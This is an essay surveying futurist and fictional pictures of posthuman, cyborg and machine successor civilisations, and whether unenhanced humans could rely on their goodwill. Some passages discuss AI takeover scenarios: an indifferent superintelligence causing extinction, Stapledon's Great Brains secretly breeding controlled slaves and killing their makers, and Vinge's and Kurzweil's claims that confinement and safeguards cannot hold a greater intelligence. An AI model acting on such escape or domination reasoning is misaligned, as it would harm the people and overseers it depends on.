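# Posthuman and cyborg civilisations, and whether humans could rely on their benevolence

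## What posthumans and cyborgs are, and what it means to rely on them

A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer clearly human. The idea comes from transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to lengthen human life and enhance physical and mental abilities. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a range of opinion on such enhancement, from transhumanists, who would make the technologies widely available and let people choose among them, to bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature. Much of that argument concerns the people who would be enhanced, but it also matters to those who would not. If enhanced people and their descendants formed a civilisation far stronger than ordinary humanity, everyone else would live within its power and would want to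 know whether it would be kind to them and whether they could depend on that kindness.

### Posthumans, transhumans and uploads

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who doesn't use new technology. He counts three general capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to situations and other people.

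One such capacity is enough to make a being posthuman. A woman with an ordinary mind and temper who stayed vigorous for three centuries would qualify, and so would a being with vast intellect and no warmth. The list doesn't include concern for weaker beings, though it does include appropriate feelings towards other people, which is close. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good to live, and he grants that others could be wretched. He explicitly sets aside the objection that posthumans would be bad for society, for instance through conflicts with humans. A reader could therefore accept his argument and still not know how posthumans would treat humans.

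Humanity+, a transhumanist membership body, warns in its FAQ *What is Transhumanism?* that "posthuman" does not imply that humans have died out. It says a posthuman could be a wholly artificial intelligence, an enhanced upload, or the result of many small additions to a living human that together amount to a profound change. An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. Humanity+ suggests that some posthumans might give up their bodies and live as patterns of information on fast networks. It rejects a looser usage in which people become posthuman simply by thinking of themselves differently.

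A transhuman is between human and posthuman, enhanced but still recognisably human. The futurist FM-2030 introduced the word as shorthand for "transitional human", and his signs of being transhuman included prostheses, plastic surgery, extensive world travel and the absence of religious belief. Humanity+ finds those signs dubious and the concept too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers are already transhuman. The vagueness does little harm here, since the word describes a transition whose exact starting point doesn't matter.

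### Who counts as a cyborg

"Cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", popularly means any product of crossing human with machine, as SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* records, and some authors extend the word to beings that are entirely electronic. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) coined it for a more modest idea, adapting astronauts' bodies to space. The paper argues that carrying a bubble of earthly air into space is a mistake, like a fish trying to live on land by taking a little water along. In its proposal, a sensor would read the astronaut's blood pressure, compare it with a target value, and make a small pump under the skin release a drug to correct the difference. Other feedback loops would handle radiation, temperature and breathing.

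All this would run without the astronaut's attention and without any change to heredity, leaving the person free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The body would change so that the mind could carry on as before. Clynes and Kline propose intervening in the mind mostly to keep it alert or to treat disorders. Because an astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medicine, they would let a crewmate or controllers on Earth trigger the dose.

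For the engineer Kevin Warwick, who has tried implants on himself, the change to the mind is what matters. His paper *Homo Technologicus* (2016) sorts the ways of joining people to technology into four cases. In the first, people wear or carry devices. In the second, they have implants that do not touch the nervous system, such as an identity chip in the arm. In the third, they have devices in the brain or nerves for treatment, as some patients with Parkinson's disease do. In the fourth, the only one that counts for him, a link between technology and the brain or nervous system takes the person well beyond the human norm. He adds that a change of software alone could turn treatment into enhancement.

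Warwick (2016), in *Transhumanism*, explains that the nervous system matters because a person whose brain is part machine, and on a network, makes moral decisions with something that is no longer purely human. A person wearing glasses, even glasses with a computer in them, remains an independent human being. Warwick has called the part-machine being a cyborg, a transhuman and *Homo technologicus* in different papers, so a reader comparing them needs to go by the definitions rather than the labels.

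Other scholars use the word "cyborg" more broadly. In *The Problem of the Sexy Cyborg*, Earle (2024) reports that Andy Clark and Donna Haraway think humans have always been cyborgs, because building tools and relying on them is what makes people human. Warwick calls the claim that we are all cyborgs "somewhat flippant". Earle sides with disability scholars, for whom the real cyborgs are people with insulin pumps, pacemakers, wheelchairs or hearing aids. He argues that films and games harm these people by showing cyborgs as either perfected bodies or horrors. On his usage, it would be absurd and rather insulting to ask whether cyborgs will spare humanity. The question makes sense only in Warwick's narrow sense of the word, where technology may alter what a being can think and what it wants.

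### From enhanced people to a civilisation

Bostrom illustrates becoming posthuman with the life of one imagined person. At first the person's bad knee heals and their mind becomes clearer. They take up the saxophone, stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football, and find new friends with whom to campaign for political prisoners. All their capacities are still within the human range. Much later the same person, now 170 years old, talks with others in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no unenhanced human could think. The old friends drop out of the story long before the language changes, while everyone involved is still plainly human.

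Many such people together would form a civilisation. They would teach, trade, do research and settle disputes in a language outsiders could not understand. They would also have successors, meaning later generations of enhanced, merged or artificial beings that descend from humans or that humans make. Each generation would start with the last one's abilities and use them to design or raise the next.

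Small steps can then add up to a large gap. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation scores 10% higher than its parents on some scale of ability. After ten generations, the score would be about 2.6 times the original level, and after thirty, about 17 times. Each generation would find its parents only slightly slow, but an unenhanced human who met the thirtieth generation would face the full 17-fold difference at once.

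The steps need not compound in this way. If the first gain were a tenth and each later gain were half the one before, no mind in the line would ever be more than about 21 per cent more able than the first. Ability is also not a single quantity on one scale. So expecting a superior civilisation depends on the assumption that better minds will keep finding ways to make still better ones at a pace that does not fade.

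Humanity+ also expects a continuum of differently enhanced people that overlaps with the unenhanced, rather than two separate camps. While that continuum lasted, unenhanced humans would always have slightly enhanced people around who could explain the more enhanced ones to them. They would lose this help if the people in between kept improving themselves and their children started from a higher level. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares the gap between humans and posthumans to the one between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or the subtleties of human relationships, and humans may be unable to form a realistic idea of posthuman concerns. If he is right, unenhanced humans would struggle to judge the intentions of the beings on whom their safety depended.

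### Five attitudes towards humans

How such a civilisation would use its power also depends on what its members want. They might be hostile, wanting to harm or dominate humans. Humanity+ bases this concern on ordinary history, in which one group of humans is always liable to decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter. Or they might be indifferent, pursuing some other goal and giving human welfare no weight. Humanity+ gives the example of a carelessly built superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that causes human extinction without being hostile to humans. The distinction might matter because an enemy would seek humans out, while an indifferent power would harm those who are in its way or whose resources it can use.

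Self-interested restraint is harder to spot from outside. Beings who show it would harm humans if they stood to gain, and hold back because they don't. Humanity+ observes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could band together and kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but don't do so in a well-organised society with enforced laws. Most tall people have no wish to enslave anyone, so the example fits only the few who would do it if they could get away with it.

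Tolerance requires more of the strong, who must leave others alone even when they would gain from interfering. The secluded, traditional communities that Humanity+ would allow would have this kind of protection. But tolerance includes no duty to help, so if such a community's harvest failed, a merely tolerant neighbour would not send grain.

Benevolence is concern for the good of unenhanced humans for their own sake. The 170-year-old posthuman Bostrom imagines has something like it, and is always ready to sympathise with people who suffer misfortune and work hard to help them recover. The same person belongs to a large voluntary organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals. These animals are perhaps the closest thing in the story to unenhanced humans, and they have no say in how they are helped.

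These attitudes can look alike when leaving humans alone is easy. A benevolent civilisation would leave a peaceful human town standing, but so would a tolerant one, a restrained one, or an indifferent one occupied elsewhere. A hostile one might do the same until it was ready to attack. Even a long record of good behaviour is therefore limited evidence of a civilisation's motives.

### Expecting kindness and relying on it

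Relying on others, in the sense used here, means staking one's safety on their conduct, and it needs better grounds than a hopeful forecast. A man may rightly expect his brother to help him through a bad winter and still keep some savings. He relies on his brother when he spends them. Unenhanced humans would rely on posthumans if they gave up the means to feed, defend or govern themselves because their powerful neighbours seemed friendly. They might also come to rely on posthumans without deciding to, by becoming the weaker party.

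Good grounds would have to pass three tests, of cost, coverage and duration.

The first consideration is how much posthumans would have to give up to help humans, because kindness is easier when resources are plentiful. Bostrom's helpful posthuman lives at a time when every day is fantastic, so we don't learn whether that person would still help if it required a sacrifice. Humanity+ itself gives a reason to think the plenty could end. If nothing travels faster than light, the resources within reach of an expanding civilisation grow at most with the cube of time, whereas a population can grow exponentially. Unless something limits the number of new people, population would eventually outgrow resources and average income would fall towards subsistence. Humanity+ makes this argument about population, but it also bears on kindness, because posthumans would then give up more by leaving unenhanced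 humans the land, energy and matter they use.

A civilisation passes the test of coverage only if even its worst powerful members are safe for humans, however good the average member is. Humanity+ warns that a lone psychopath with destructive, self-replicating nanotechnology could annihilate life on Earth if nobody had built defences first. Suppose a thousand members each hold such power, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of never turning it on humans. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them ever does is only about 37 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, and members who policed one another could do much better. Minds on a shared network, of the kind Warwick expects, might decide as one, in which case either all of them would turn their power on humans or none would.

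The conduct also has to last, both as each being changes and from one generation to the next. Humanity+ says many transhumanists want control over their own desires and moods. A being with that power could protect its concern for humans from erosion, or remove it as a distraction. Small chances of loss add up here too. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the concern it inherited, and no generation recovered it once lost, the chance that it survived twenty generations would be about 36 per cent.

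No one can be certain, and people sensibly rely on surgeons and pilots without certainty. But the standard should be higher for a species handing over its safety, because it may not get a second try, whereas a patient can sometimes change surgeons.

None of these tests depends on motive. People rely every day on strangers without knowing whether they are kind, because the law deters harm. Posthumans who held back only out of self-interest could pass all three tests for as long as that interest lasted, while sincerely benevolent ones could fail if they were outvoted, impoverished or replaced. Whether posthumans would be kind is therefore a separate question from whether humans could rely on them.

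Writers fall into roughly four camps. Some think that enhanced beings would have no reason to harm humans. Warwick expects cyborgs to treat humans as humans treat animals. He had already written in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) that cyborgs could act against humanity's interests. Humanity+ trusts laws and institutions, which already protect weaker citizens from stronger ones. Others would avoid the problem by having humans join their successors, or accept that humans should give way to them.

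## How futurists have pictured the civilisations that follow us

Scientists and novelists have been describing humanity's successors in detail for about a century. Most were mainly interested in the successors and often gave ordinary humans only a page or two near the end. Those pages show whether each writer had thought about what would keep humans safe and, if so, what they thought it would be.

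### Bernal's human zoo

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the crystallographer Bernal (1929) imagines an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. He chooses to give up his body, and surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments that supply sight and hearing and to machines that move things. Bernal admits that the man might at first perform worse than a healthy person, but thinks he would still be better off than if he had died.

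Bernal expects the operation to become a regular stage of life in time. People would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in ordinary bodies, with much of that time given to dancing, poetry and love-making, and then become brains in short rigid cylinders, with limbs and sense organs they could swap as needed. He also expects the cylinders to link up into compound minds, because a surgeon who can connect a nerve to a wire can also connect two brains. Each member would pass its memories to the others before it died, and the compound mind would live on unless a disaster struck. Many of these people would live in space, in hollow globes about ten miles across, which colonists would build mostly from asteroids. Mechanised people would have an advantage there because they need little air and food.

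Bernal gives something like this scheme about an even chance. He also asks whether all of humanity would take part. He thinks earlier aristocracies never broke away for good because they differed only superficially from everyone else and were not moving any further ahead. Scientists who kept rebuilding their own bodies would differ deeply from other people, and the difference would keep growing. Bernal imagines a class of experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, doing this while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty and took little notice. By the time the majority realised that something frightening had happened, they would be unable to stop it.

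Bernal sees obstacles to the split. Science needs technical help from outside and has to recruit its talent from the whole population. Scientists also feel that they belong with other people, and Bernal says nobody would be more shocked than they would by the suggestion that they were abandoning most of mankind. But he expects these ties to weaken. Scientific bodies would gain their own money and then something close to political independence, and outsiders would become less able to judge what the experiments were about. Scientists would come to identify with the progress of science more than with humanity, perhaps without ever deciding to.

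Bernal says much less about those left behind. There might not be room for both kinds on one planet, and the better organised beings would then reduce the others' numbers in what he calls self-defence. If they had already moved into space, they could leave the Earth to the old mankind and regard them with "a curious reverence". The planet might become a human zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants never realised they were there for observation and experiment. Bernal says this should please both sides.

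The arrangement seems unlikely to last. Bernal expects his globes to compete for sunlight and for the asteroids they need to grow, and their builders eventually to turn the stars into efficient heat engines. For such a civilisation, leaving a whole planet alone would mean giving up more and more energy and material. The reverence is also insecure, because Bernal thinks mechanised people would control their own feelings, and he leaves open whether they would be emotional or purely rational. He also expects the changes to the body to go ahead before anyone knows what they will do to the mind. Elsewhere in the book, the original human line dwindles until it disappears or survives as a curious relic. In a foreword dated 1968, Bernal wrote that the closing chapters, which include the zoo, needed the most alteration.

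### Stapledon's eighteen species

A year after Bernal's essay, Stapledon (1930) told the future of humanity in a novel, *Last and First Men*. Its narrator belongs to the eighteenth human species and looks back over about two billion years, as Heller (2022) notes in *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*. Some of these species evolve naturally, while others are deliberately created by the species before them. Having so many species lets the novel cover several quite different relations between the strong and the weak.

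In *Last and First Men*, present-day humans are the First Men. Wars and disasters wreck their civilisation, and their last tribes eventually live among the Second Men, who are bigger, cleverer and far more sympathetic. The First Men cannot normally interbreed with the Second Men, and they cannot live up to the culture spreading around them. The narrator says they "faded out", although nobody attacks them.

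The Second Men are capable of compassion. After a species of clever monkeys in Africa kills one of their expeditions, they return without seeking revenge and learn to trade with the killers. They protest when they see the monkeys torturing another species, the degenerate descendants of a human ship's crew. Yet ordinary humans still die out alongside the Second Men, who seem to have tolerated them without preventing their extinction.

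Stapledon's Third Men deliberately create beings superior to themselves. Their first attempt is a brain twelve feet across with almost no body, which goes mad and dies after four years. A later brain fills a concrete turret about forty feet wide and learns everything its makers can teach it in about sixty years. It has curiosity and a love of construction but no fear, anger, sexual feeling or tenderness, and it feels no gratitude for its attendants' devotion. It becomes ruler of the state because its advice is so good.

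For a long time the brain's rule works tolerably well. It cares nothing for its subjects' troubles, but it wants healthy and capable servants. It despises their religion of life but soon learns to hide its contempt, because the religion is useful. Its restraint is self-interested, but a subject could easily mistake it for wisdom or even goodwill.

The brain then has some ten thousand others built, which Stapledon calls the Fourth Men or Great Brains. After about three thousand years their research begins to stall. They decide to multiply their number a thousandfold, which means more work and less pleasure for the Third Men, and they order the slaughter of all useless animals. The Third Men rebel by withholding food from their rulers. But the Great Brains have tolerated the Third Men only because they needed them, and have been secretly breeding a race of slaves whose minds they can control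 at a distance. They use these slaves to kill everyone else, apart from a few specimens in cages.

The Great Brains torment the caged specimens for thousands of years in search of a better kind of brain. Gradually they notice that the creatures are as convinced of the value of love and art as the Brains are of the value of knowledge. They conclude that their own grasp of what is valuable is defective and that they cannot repair it. So they design the Fifth Men, who have a natural aptitude for altruistic love, hoping that these beings will reach the knowledge they cannot. The Great Brains then fail to understand the Fifth Men and try to tyrannise them, and the Fifth Men destroy their makers in a war.

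The Fifth Men come closest in these chapters to a benevolent civilisation. They live for thousands of years, share one another's experience by telepathy and have abolished poverty. Then they learn that the moon will fall on the Earth, and they must move to Venus or die. Intelligent creatures already live in the Venusian ocean, and the Fifth Men try to communicate with them but fail. They question their right to invade, but reason that they appear to be the higher type, that the natives' civilisation is doomed anyway because its radioactive fuel is running out, and that humanity has no other refuge. The oxygen that the Fifth Men release into the air is already killing the natives slowly, so they build submarines and exterminate them quickly. Some of the Fifth Men say afterwards that they did it in love, while others never get over the guilt.

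The Venusians were not human and attacked the settlers, so they are not quite comparable to a peaceful human town. Still, the Fifth Men clearly put their own survival ahead of their moral concern for the Venusians. Their kindness was real, and it shaped how they felt about the killing and, to some extent, how they did it.

In his preface, Stapledon calls the novel an attempt at myth and says that trying to prophesy such events is futile. His story can show that gentle successors might conceivably let humans fade away, or kill under pressure, but not that they probably would. The successors' good character would therefore not by itself guarantee human safety.

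### Moravec's retired humans and their descendants in space

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pictures a future in which the human race gives way to "its own artificial progeny". He reasons that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture has so far needed human bodies to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he argues, culture will no longer need human bodies, and machines will have outcompeted human DNA.

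Moravec welcomes this prospect and does not see it as oblivion. He thinks it a terrible waste that much of what a person learns with great effort dies with that person. Humans, unlike blind evolution, can also choose distant goals, and he wants them to use that ability to create minds that see further still. If the machines are humanity's children, humans could be glad of their success, as a parent could, but they may still want to know who will provide for them.

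In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040, a date he later postponed to about 2050 in *Rise of the Robots*. Robots would take over nearly all work, and people would vote themselves an income from taxes on the robot companies. The retirement age would fall until everyone was retired from birth. Moravec calls the result a long, comfortable retirement for the whole "original-model human race", and he points to Switzerland and the Gulf oil states as evidence that people can live contentedly on wealth that others produce.

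In Moravec's design, humans would keep control by writing laws into the companies themselves. A powerful reasoning system works out what a company could do, and a much simpler system, set by humans, determines which outcomes it pursues. A company built this way would have no motive to cheat, though it might sometimes interpret the rules creatively. Lawful companies would act together against any that broke the law, and competition law would break up those that grew too large. Robots would not have the vote, which would be one of the few advantages humans had left.

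Corporate law would not bind people who rebuilt themselves as robots, so Moravec suggests letting people on Earth improve their bodies and minds only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal standing as a human, along with their income, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space. He calls these emigrants "Exes", a word he also uses for company divisions in space whose parent firms have collapsed. The Exes would redesign themselves freely, and some might grow to the size of planets.

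The people on Earth would then have superhuman neighbours outside their law. Moravec gives two reasons why the Exes might behave well. Those who had once been human would probably stay decent, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath. Exes would also live for a very long time and remember billions of others, so a cheat could never escape its reputation and a trustworthy Ex would find partners everywhere. He adds that each Ex might keep basic principles that it rarely altered, even as it rebuilt everything else.

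The argument from reputation is a good one for beings who have something to offer each other. Its force for unenhanced humans depends on whether other Exes would think worse of an Ex that harmed them, and Moravec's description isn't encouraging. He says that an Ex which falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, meaning that others take its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own use, and that this may be the routine fate of people who wait too long on Earth before leaving. If an Ex can eat latecomers and still be thought decent, humans who never left would have little reason to trust its reputation. The built-in laws don't help much either, because Moravec expects them to lose their importance in the former companies, which would alter themselves without direction from human voters. He does suggest that the lawful companies might have to defend the planet.

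In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec described an orphaned research division as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), the magazine article based on the interview, describes the machine civilisation eventually absorbing the Earth, which Moravec considered both inevitable and desirable. According to the article's headline, the robots would love us, but Moravec, as quoted by Elon University, said that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them.

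Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) keeps the same order of events. Blackwell's summarises it as mass unemployment, then a very comfortable period, then robots that supplant humans as their evolutionary heirs. The Futurist (1999) describes the companies in between, which compete for customers, mine asteroids and redesign themselves until they evolve like living things. Moravec describes institutions to support only the comfortable period. For the time after it, he says much more about why the heirs are worth having than about what protects the people who made them.

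### Vinge's amplified humans and Pearson's new species

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, doubted that anyone could describe the successors in such detail. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gives four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. A computer might become intelligent by itself, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once it did, he thought, the old ways of predicting events would fail, because the beings shaping events would be cleverer than anyone predicting them.

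Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for routes to superhuman intelligence that start with human beings, and thought they deserved more attention than they were getting. He was not sure they were safer, even though the result would begin as a person. Humans evolved over a long period in which competition was deadly, so amplified individuals could form a rather sinister elite. A mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than one developed from a human one.

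Vinge lists possible fates for everyone else and does not settle on one. Humans might die out, or they might survive in a worse state, since minds of human ability could be useful as components in larger systems. He mentions, as a hopeful idea, the mathematician I. J. Good's rule about how to treat one's inferiors, but doesn't claim that the successors would follow it. He also argues that confining a superhuman machine would not work for long, and that strict built-in rules would limit its abilities, which would give competitors a reason to build less restricted ones. He concludes that humans could influence the starting conditions and should try to, but could not count on the result.

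Ian Pearson, for many years the futurologist of the British telecoms company BT, imagined the transition as a series of new species. It runs from *Homo optimus*, whose genes people have improved, through beings who join their brains to computers, to *Homo machinus*, a mind that lives entirely in machines. Several of these species could exist at the same time. A *Homo optimus* would be more powerful than an unenhanced human but less powerful than *Homo machinus*, so it might have its own reasons to care how the strong treat the weak. Pearson's sequence does not settle how any of these species would behave towards the ones before it.

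### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects most people to become part of the superior civilisation. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he describes the year 2099, when most intelligent beings are software and can take whatever bodies they like. He calls the people who still think with the brain cells they were born with "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", or MOSHs. People without implants cannot meaningfully join conversations with those who have them, so the gap is about as wide as the one Bostrom imagined between ordinary speech and the language of his 170-year-old posthuman.

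In the world Kurzweil describes, special laws protect MOSHs (Mostly Original Substrate Humans). The majority keeps these laws partly out of regard for its own origins, a feeling close to affection for an elderly relative. The protection costs very little, because software minds are far richer than anyone today and MOSHs are few.

Kurzweil gives fuller reasons in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that machine intelligence will grow out of human civilisation, sit inside people's bodies and brains, and reflect human values because it will be us. He therefore thinks the best way to secure a good outcome is to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, so that the merged civilisation inherits them. He admits that no technical safeguard could be guaranteed to contain a greater intelligence that tried to get round it.

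Kurzweil's argument is strongest for the people who merge, because they would have a share in the new civilisation's decisions. MOSHs, who do not merge, would have no such share and would depend on the majority continuing to value its human origins. Kurzweil's case that it would do so depends on the human values he expects it to inherit, which include tolerance but also the habits of competition that worried Vinge.

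### What is supposed to keep humans safe

In some of these pictures ordinary humans have a comfortable home, and in others they have none. The last column of the table shows which writers give reasons for the humans' fate and which only describe it.

| Picture | Origin of the successors | Size of the gap | Place left for humans | What keeps humans safe there | Does the author argue for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
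| Bernal | Surgery on a scientific minority, then linked brains | New bodies and shared minds, perhaps a new species | The Earth, possibly as a zoo | Distance and some reverence | For the split, but hardly for the zoo |
| Stapledon, Second Men | Natural evolution | Greater intelligence and sympathy, normally no interbreeding | None in the end | Nothing, though nobody attacks them | No, it is fiction |
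| Stapledon, Great Brains | The Third Men build them | Servants cannot understand their own errands | Service, then cages | Their usefulness, while it lasts | No, it is fiction |
| Moravec | Robot companies, and people who leave the Earth | Minds up to the size of planets | A tax-funded retirement on Earth | Law at first, then distance and reputation | Yes for the retirement, thinly for what follows |
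| Vinge | Machines, networks, implants or biology | Too wide for prediction | Open, with extinction possible | Nothing dependable | He argues that safeguards are weak |
| Pearson | Better genes, then computer links, then machine minds | Wider with each new species | The sequence leaves it open | The sequence leaves it open | No |
| Kurzweil | People merge with their machines | The unenhanced cannot follow the conversation | A small minority | Affection for ancestors, and law | Yes, from shared descent and values |

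Bernal, Moravec and Kurzweil all argue at length that successors will arise. Only Moravec and Kurzweil put much work into showing that humans could live safely beside them, and Moravec's work covers mainly the period when humans are still in charge. Vinge argues that nobody should feel sure of the outcome. The other fates are described as part of an imagined future, without arguments that they would happen. A reader who finds Bernal's zoo or Stapledon's cages more vivid than Kurzweil's protective laws has learned very little about which is likelier.

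Among later writers, James Lovelock uses *Novacene* to describe electronic cyborgs that, like humans, need a cool planet. Hugo de Garis describes human factions going to war over whether to build godlike machines.

The older pictures rely heavily on distance to keep humans safe. Bernal and Moravec both send the successors into space and leave the Earth to people who would rather stay as they are. This solution is attractive because humans could tolerate even an indifferent civilisation if it lived in another part of the solar system. But both writers also describe successors who grow without any obvious limit and compete for matter and energy. Distance would protect humans only until some of those successors wanted the Earth. After that, humans would have to defend themselves or rely on the successors' goodwill.

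The writers disagree most sharply about how human ancestry would affect such a neighbour's character. Moravec thinks that people who turned themselves into something greater would remain humanly decent, and Kurzweil expects a whole civilisation to keep its human values. Vinge thinks the human inheritance might be the dangerous part. None of them had amplified humans to observe, and ordinary human decency is a poor guide to what people would do with so much more power. If Vinge is right, a cyborg that was once an ordinary person could be more dangerous than a machine with no human ancestry.

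## The view that enhanced beings would have no reason to harm humans

Kurzweil and Moravec hoped that humanity's successors would stay decent because they came from decent people. Chu (2014) puts much less weight on character in *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, an excerpt from his book *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*. He argues that beings far more capable than humans would need different things than humans do and could get them without a fight, so they would have no motive for violence. *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2014) introduces Chu as a professor of economics and former chief economist for General Motors, and much of Chu's argument is about scarcity and cost. He calls the beings transhumans, though most of what he says concerns beings so advanced that Bostrom would call them posthumans.

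If the argument works, humans could be safe without anyone being kind to them.

### Chu's case, step by step

Chu sees no reason why robots or genetically modified people would have to share the human instinct to kill, which he says serves to remove rivals for resources and mates in a shared space. He is responding to a common fear that artificial or altered minds without human moral instincts might kill people without mercy, and that beings able to copy themselves easily might lack the fear of death, on which almost all law enforcement depends. He thinks designs that did inherit human instincts would probably do badly in a complex posthuman world, and that robots able to reprogram themselves would recognise this.

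He then cites Gause's law, an ecological rule that competition is fiercest between species with identical needs. Posthumans would have very different needs, so he concludes that they are "extremely unlikely to be close competitors with humans".

Many Neolithic villages seem to have had no defences, and Chu suggests that this was because people who ran short of land could move elsewhere. Once the frontier had closed, war became a way of keeping numbers down. He argues that technology keeps opening new frontiers. Hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the Earth supporting seven billion people, and humanity's yearly energy use still equals only about an hour of the sunlight that reaches the upper atmosphere. Posthumans would be better than humans at tapping such supplies. With bodies designed for inhospitable places, they would no more want the human niche than people today want to fight wild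 animals for food.

Chu adds that crime and exploitation come from need and weakness, citing the history of Spanish conquest and the modern protection of wildlife. Trade would lower the risk further, because fighting makes sense only when seizing goods takes fewer resources than buying them. Distance would also lower it, if the new beings settled in oceans, deserts or outer space. He thinks the most fundamental point is that they would develop new values and motives. He says an eagle is just as stuck in its narrow niche as a rabbit, though people tend to picture the strong and the weak as these two animals. He doubts that a posthuman's strength would lie in overpowering humans.

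He calls the peaceful outcome "not a certainty", though he considers it the most likely, and accepts that a struggle between species could wipe out intelligent life in one place. He also believes that all the close relatives of *Homo sapiens* were wiped out as it spread, apart from great apes in jungles that humans could not reach.

### What Gause's law requires

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states that "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other completely. The principle is also named after the biologist G. F. Gause, though Hardin points out that Gause never stated it.

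Chu's argument requires that species that live differently will coexist, but the principle only rules out permanent coexistence between species that live in the same way. Hardin calls ecological difference the necessary condition for coexistence, so something else might still prevent it. For example, a town that floods a valley to store drinking water drowns the valley's orchids. The townspeople and the orchids live in very different ways, but both need the valley floor.

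Posthumans' reasons to harm humans would depend on whether the two shared a limiting resource, meaning one whose shortage restricts their numbers or activities. They are unlikely to compete for food or mates if posthumans don't eat or reproduce sexually, but they could compete for land, energy and matter. Minds that run on computers need electricity, space for the machines and material to build them. Unenhanced humans need sunlit land to grow crops, so both could want the same land even if their daily lives had nothing in common.

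Hardin uses an imaginary savings bank to show that one population can displace another without hostility. The bank has two depositors and pays one of them 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. Eventually the depositor with the lower rate has nothing. Starting from equal balances, the depositor with the higher rate would need about 47,000 years to hold 99 per cent of the money, because the rates are so close. If one population doubled every year, as beings made in factories might, while the other grew by 1 per cent, the same shift would take about seven years.

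A limit on the total and a difference in growth rates are enough for one depositor to crowd out the other, even if neither attacks the other or knows that the other exists. Chu's reasons for expecting little violence remove neither condition.

Hardin also quotes Darwin, who thought that competition was generally most severe between closely related forms, and that an improved form tends to exterminate its nearest kin, including the parent species. This counts against Chu's argument at the start of the transition. The first enhanced people would live in the same cities as everyone else, eat the same food and apply for the same jobs. They could still have children with unenhanced people, so Hardin's principle would not strictly apply, but their needs would be nearly identical. Chu's own remark about the relatives of early humans fits Darwin's pattern. By the time the successors' needs had diverged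 enough to support his argument, they might already own much of what unenhanced humans live on.

Ecology does not show that humans would lose, either. In experiments that Hardin describes, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when the researchers held conditions as steady as they could. When two similar species do live side by side, believers in the principle assume they differ in some way that nobody has found yet. Hardin accepts that no observation could refute the principle by itself, but defends it as part of a larger theory.

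Armstrong and McGehee's *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* further weakens the case for competitive exclusion with a mathematical model in which any number of species can live on four resources. They found that earlier proofs of exclusion had all assumed that a species' growth rate changes linearly with the supply of each resource. Without that assumption, species can sometimes outnumber the resources they live on. So humans might survive while sharing land and energy with posthumans, but they would still need a reason to think that posthumans would leave them enough.

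### Whether successors would stop growing

Plentiful resources would remove one reason for enhanced beings to harm humans if demand stopped rising. Chu's comparison with sunlight implies that the Earth receives nearly nine thousand times the energy that humanity uses, but energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would take up all of it in about 460 years. Posthumans could look for more in space, though Humanity+ warns that exponential growth could outrun the supply there too.

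The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that an advanced civilisation would not keep expanding. He contrasts two deliberately simple models. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps adding members. A "city-state" stays compact and works at using its resources more efficiently, above all for computation, because delays and noise make a widely scattered civilisation less efficient. He thinks the city-state is a much better guide to the future.

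Ćirković's main reason is that advanced civilisations would lack the evolutionary motive to expand. Living things fill every available niche because natural selection has favoured those that did. He expects advanced civilisations to consist of uploads, robots or perhaps a single shared mind, which would have no genes to pass on and no competing species to crowd out. He accuses many transhumanists of inconsistency because they explain human ambitions by evolution but expect beings no longer subject to biological evolution to keep them. He adds that conquest requires a lot of resources, especially in inhabited places, and that a state with massive military forces may be tempted to use them against its own citizens. Astronomers have also seen no sign of civilisations that span whole galaxies. He considers his weakest evidence to be human history, in which he counts far more city-states than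 empires.

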